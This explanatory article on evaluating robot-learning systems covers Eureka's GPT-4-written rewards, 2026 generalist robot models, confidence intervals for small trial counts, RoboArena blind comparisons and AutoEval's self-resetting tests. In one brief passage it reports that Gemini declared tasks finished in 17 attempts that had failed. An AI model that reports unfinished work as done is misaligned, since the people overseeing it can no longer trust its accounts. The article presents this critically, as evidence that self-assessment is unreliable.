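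Raters scored several aspects of each attempt, and the team combined the scores into one verdict. An espresso counted as a success if the robot completed every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as a spill, and a box counted if the robot folded, labelled and stacked it within 600 seconds. In most of the failures with boxes, the robot ran out of time, so a longer limit would have raised the success rate without any change in the robot. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs people for labels, corrections and resets. One round of practice with boxes took 960 attempts, and an operator stepped in during some of them.

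### Letting a language model write the reward

Engineers usually find shaping rewards by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave this job to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the state and actions, and wrote 16 reward functions. A program trained a policy with each one and measured how well each policy did the task. GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a record of how its terms changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each run had five rounds, and five separate runs produced 400 candidate rewards per task.

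Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Their breakdown supports a slightly weaker claim, that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other). Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen in a simulated five-fingered hand. The policy first had to learn to turn the pen to arbitrary positions, and without that stage it never completed a spin.

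Eureka automates reward shaping but still relies on a hand-written measure of success. It picked the best of the 16 candidate rewards using a measure that the designers of the simulated tasks had already written. If that measure had counted a flipped brick as a grasped one, Eureka would have selected rewards that trained the robot to flip bricks.

When no adequate measure exists, a person has to judge the robot's behavior instead. Ma and colleagues tried this with a running humanoid. After each round, a person described what was wrong with the movement, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to the one from the best automatic reward, although it was a little slower. The automatic measure did not include how stable the gait looked.

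### The general-purpose robots of 2026

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a newer model, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents as a generalist that people can steer. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a four-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network that generates movements, and is meant to recombine skills from its training. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with 'Untrained' Skills*, the model can fold shirts with a new robot for which the company had no shirt-folding data, and can work out how to use an appliance while a person coaches it in words. These claims concern what the robot can do at all, not how often it succeeds.

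Figures from paying customers have a similar gap. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays Physical Intelligence's results for an earlier model, which ran a laundry robot without human help 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. In an eight-hour shift, 92% leaves about 38 minutes of human help. But a robot that folds a shirt badly still counts as autonomous if nobody steps in. Like a self-driving car's miles between disengagements, the figure would improve if the supervisor missed errors.

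General models not built for robots can also control them by looking at images and issuing commands. In *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. Extra perception tools help a good deal. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Astra succeeded in 93.3% of 60 test set-ups with such tools and in 63.3% with camera images alone, but the tools raised the average attempt time from four and a half minutes to over seven.

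These models' assessments of their own work are unreliable. Gemini failed in 50 of the same 60 set-ups when it had only camera images, and it ended 17 of those failed attempts by reporting that it was done.

A written test in a simulator is stricter and more informative. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes ten attempts by different models to insert a plug. The plug had to end up within half a centimetre of its target position and within 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, of the right angle. None passed. Gemini 4 Argon's plug met the angle condition, at 4 degrees off, but was almost 16 centimetres from its target position.

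### What twenty trials can show

A person usually scores a physical robot, and people disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went into the sink, but the robot hesitated over the table and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success.

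One recommended way to score robot policies is to write the success criteria before the trials, for instance that the cup must be back on the table and upright. The person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and somebody else should apply them, because an outsider is more likely to notice what is unclear. The evaluator should also switch between policies within one session without knowing which is running.

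The last precaution guards against changes in the room as well as bias. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials from the same starting arrangements. If nothing relevant had changed, the chance of such an uneven split would have been about 0.2%. A team that tested its old policy before the reorganisation and its new one afterwards could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was better.

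Even with perfect scoring, a small number of trials leaves a lot of doubt. If a robot succeeds in a share p̂ of n trials, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
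| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

If two policies both have a true success rate of 62.5% and each gets 20 trials, their results will differ by at least five successes about one time in seven. A score of 15 against 10 is therefore weak evidence that one policy is better. *ManipScope* has five trials per scene. GPT-6 Astra put a can on a coaster in three of its five, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in one, which is almost no evidence of which model is better at that task. But GPT-6 Astra's total of 185 out of 240, against 58 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, leaves no real doubt that it did better on the benchmark as a whole.

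The number of trials needed rises quickly as the policies get closer. This table gives the approximate number per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 58 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 85% and 90% | 690 |

Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials. That is enough to show that HIL-SERL beats imitation at fitting a timing belt, where the success rates were 100% and 2%. It is rarely enough to show that a policy has improved since last month. With 20 trials per policy, an engineer would detect the difference between success rates of 50% and 75% only about a third of the time.

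Scoring takes more work as a robot's abilities grow. A robot that only opens one drawer needs one test, but trying each of 1,000 tasks 20 times takes 20,000 attempts. Success also depends on the kitchen, the lighting and the objects. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thorough comparison of one general policy, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work. At that pace, 20,000 attempts would take about 800 hours. Engineers would have to repeat them after every update, because training that improves one skill can damage another.

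Random sampling helps if the engineers want only an average success rate. One attempt at each of 5,000 randomly chosen combinations of task and kitchen would estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate would not show which tasks the robot fails at, and a buyer who wants a robot for laundry has little use for an average over 1,000 chores.

### Blind comparisons at seven universities

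*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) shared the work of testing seven general policies among seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator receives two policies without knowing which they are, arranges a scene, makes up a task and runs both from nearly the same starting point. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice.

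The simplest way to rank the policies from these choices is to use the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, with a strength for each policy in place of a clip's total reward. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. When one policy's strength is 1 higher than another's, evaluators prefer it 73% of the time. The formula doesn't account for the task, although evaluators learn nothing about either policy from a task that is far too hard for both. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how hard a task is and how well it suits each policy, which made the ranking more accurate.

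To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, which turned 612 comparisons into 4,284 attempts. The average progress scores from these attempts served as the reference. The blind comparisons agreed with it much better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the reference came from the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons, which gave the comparisons an advantage over the conventional test.

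The evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more quickly or confidently. A success rate would not have captured this preference. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to use, and it can't easily isolate the effect of one change, such as a moved camera, because every evaluator sets up a different scene. Atreya and colleagues warn that developers could eventually tune their policies to please evaluators, though they think this is less likely while robots still fail so often.

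### A robot that runs its own tests

Zhou and colleagues automated most of the human work in testing robots. For each test scene, they collected about 1,000 images of success and failure in under ten minutes and trained a vision-language model to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They also recorded about 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back and trained a reset policy to imitate them. The system can then run a robot arm through the task, score the result, restore the scene and start again. If it can't restore the scene, it messages a person.

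In one 24-hour run, the system completed about 850 attempts at opening and closing a drawer and needed a person three times. At that rate, it could compare a policy that succeeds 85% of the time with one that succeeds 90% of the time in less than two days. The cheap motors overheated after about eight hours and the scores drifted, so the robot now rests for 20 minutes every six hours.

To measure agreement with human scoring, the team tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 attempts per policy and task. The correlation between the automatic and human success rates averaged 0.942, though a system that rated every policy ten points too high would still get a perfect 1. The team also measured how badly the automatic scores changed the order of the policies. For each policy, they took the largest true gap between it and any policy wrongly ranked above or below it, then averaged these gaps.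 If the true rates are 80%, 60% and 30% and the first two are swapped, the gaps are 20, 20 and 0 points, averaging about 13. AutoEval's average was 1.5 points.

Its scores for individual attempts are less certain than its averages. In a check of 50 attempts to put a toy eggplant in a sink, it wrongly counted three as successes after the reset policy had failed to restore the scene. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the comparison with human scoring covers the whole system and does not test the classifier separately.

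More trials can't remove errors of this kind. The example detector from the section on grasping recognised 95% of successes and 80% of failures. It would score policies with true success rates of 85% and 90% at 83.75% and 87.5%, shrinking the gap from 5 points to 3.75. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1,370 trials per policy, twice as many as with perfect scoring, assuming the detector has the same error rates for both policies. If one policy tends to leave the eggplant on the rim of the sink, where the detector is often wrong, extra trials only make the wrong result look more certain.

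### Simulators and predicted video

Engineers can test a policy without a physical robot. The easiest way is to compare its actions with those in recordings it hasn't trained on, using the same kind of error that imitation learning minimises. Zhou and colleagues found that this error was misleading for choosing a policy, because policies with lower error tended to do worse at the real task. As with recorded drives, a policy can match a person's next movement and still fail to complete the task.

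Scoring policies in a simulator worked better, but not reliably. Zhou and colleagues tested policies in SIMPLER, which copies the appearance of real test scenes. The results sometimes matched the real robot's well, such as when opening a drawer. But the policy Open-π0, which often succeeded in putting the eggplant in the real sink, did very badly at the same task in simulation. Differences in images and physics affect some policies more than others, so an engineer can't correct for them by adding a fixed number of points. Zhou and colleagues left cloth folding out of the simulated tests because the simulator didn't support soft objects.

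A learned video model can replace the hand-built simulator. It predicts what the camera would show after each command, and the policy responds to the predicted images as it would to real ones. In WorldGym, one such system, GPT-4o then labels the predicted video as a success or a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues report that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on recordings from a real robot, compared with an average of 0.69 across the varied sources in FailBench. WorldGym, however, uses it on generated video. If the video model shows a gripper lifting a cup that the real fingers would have missed, GPT-4o can describe the video correctly and still be wrong about the robot.
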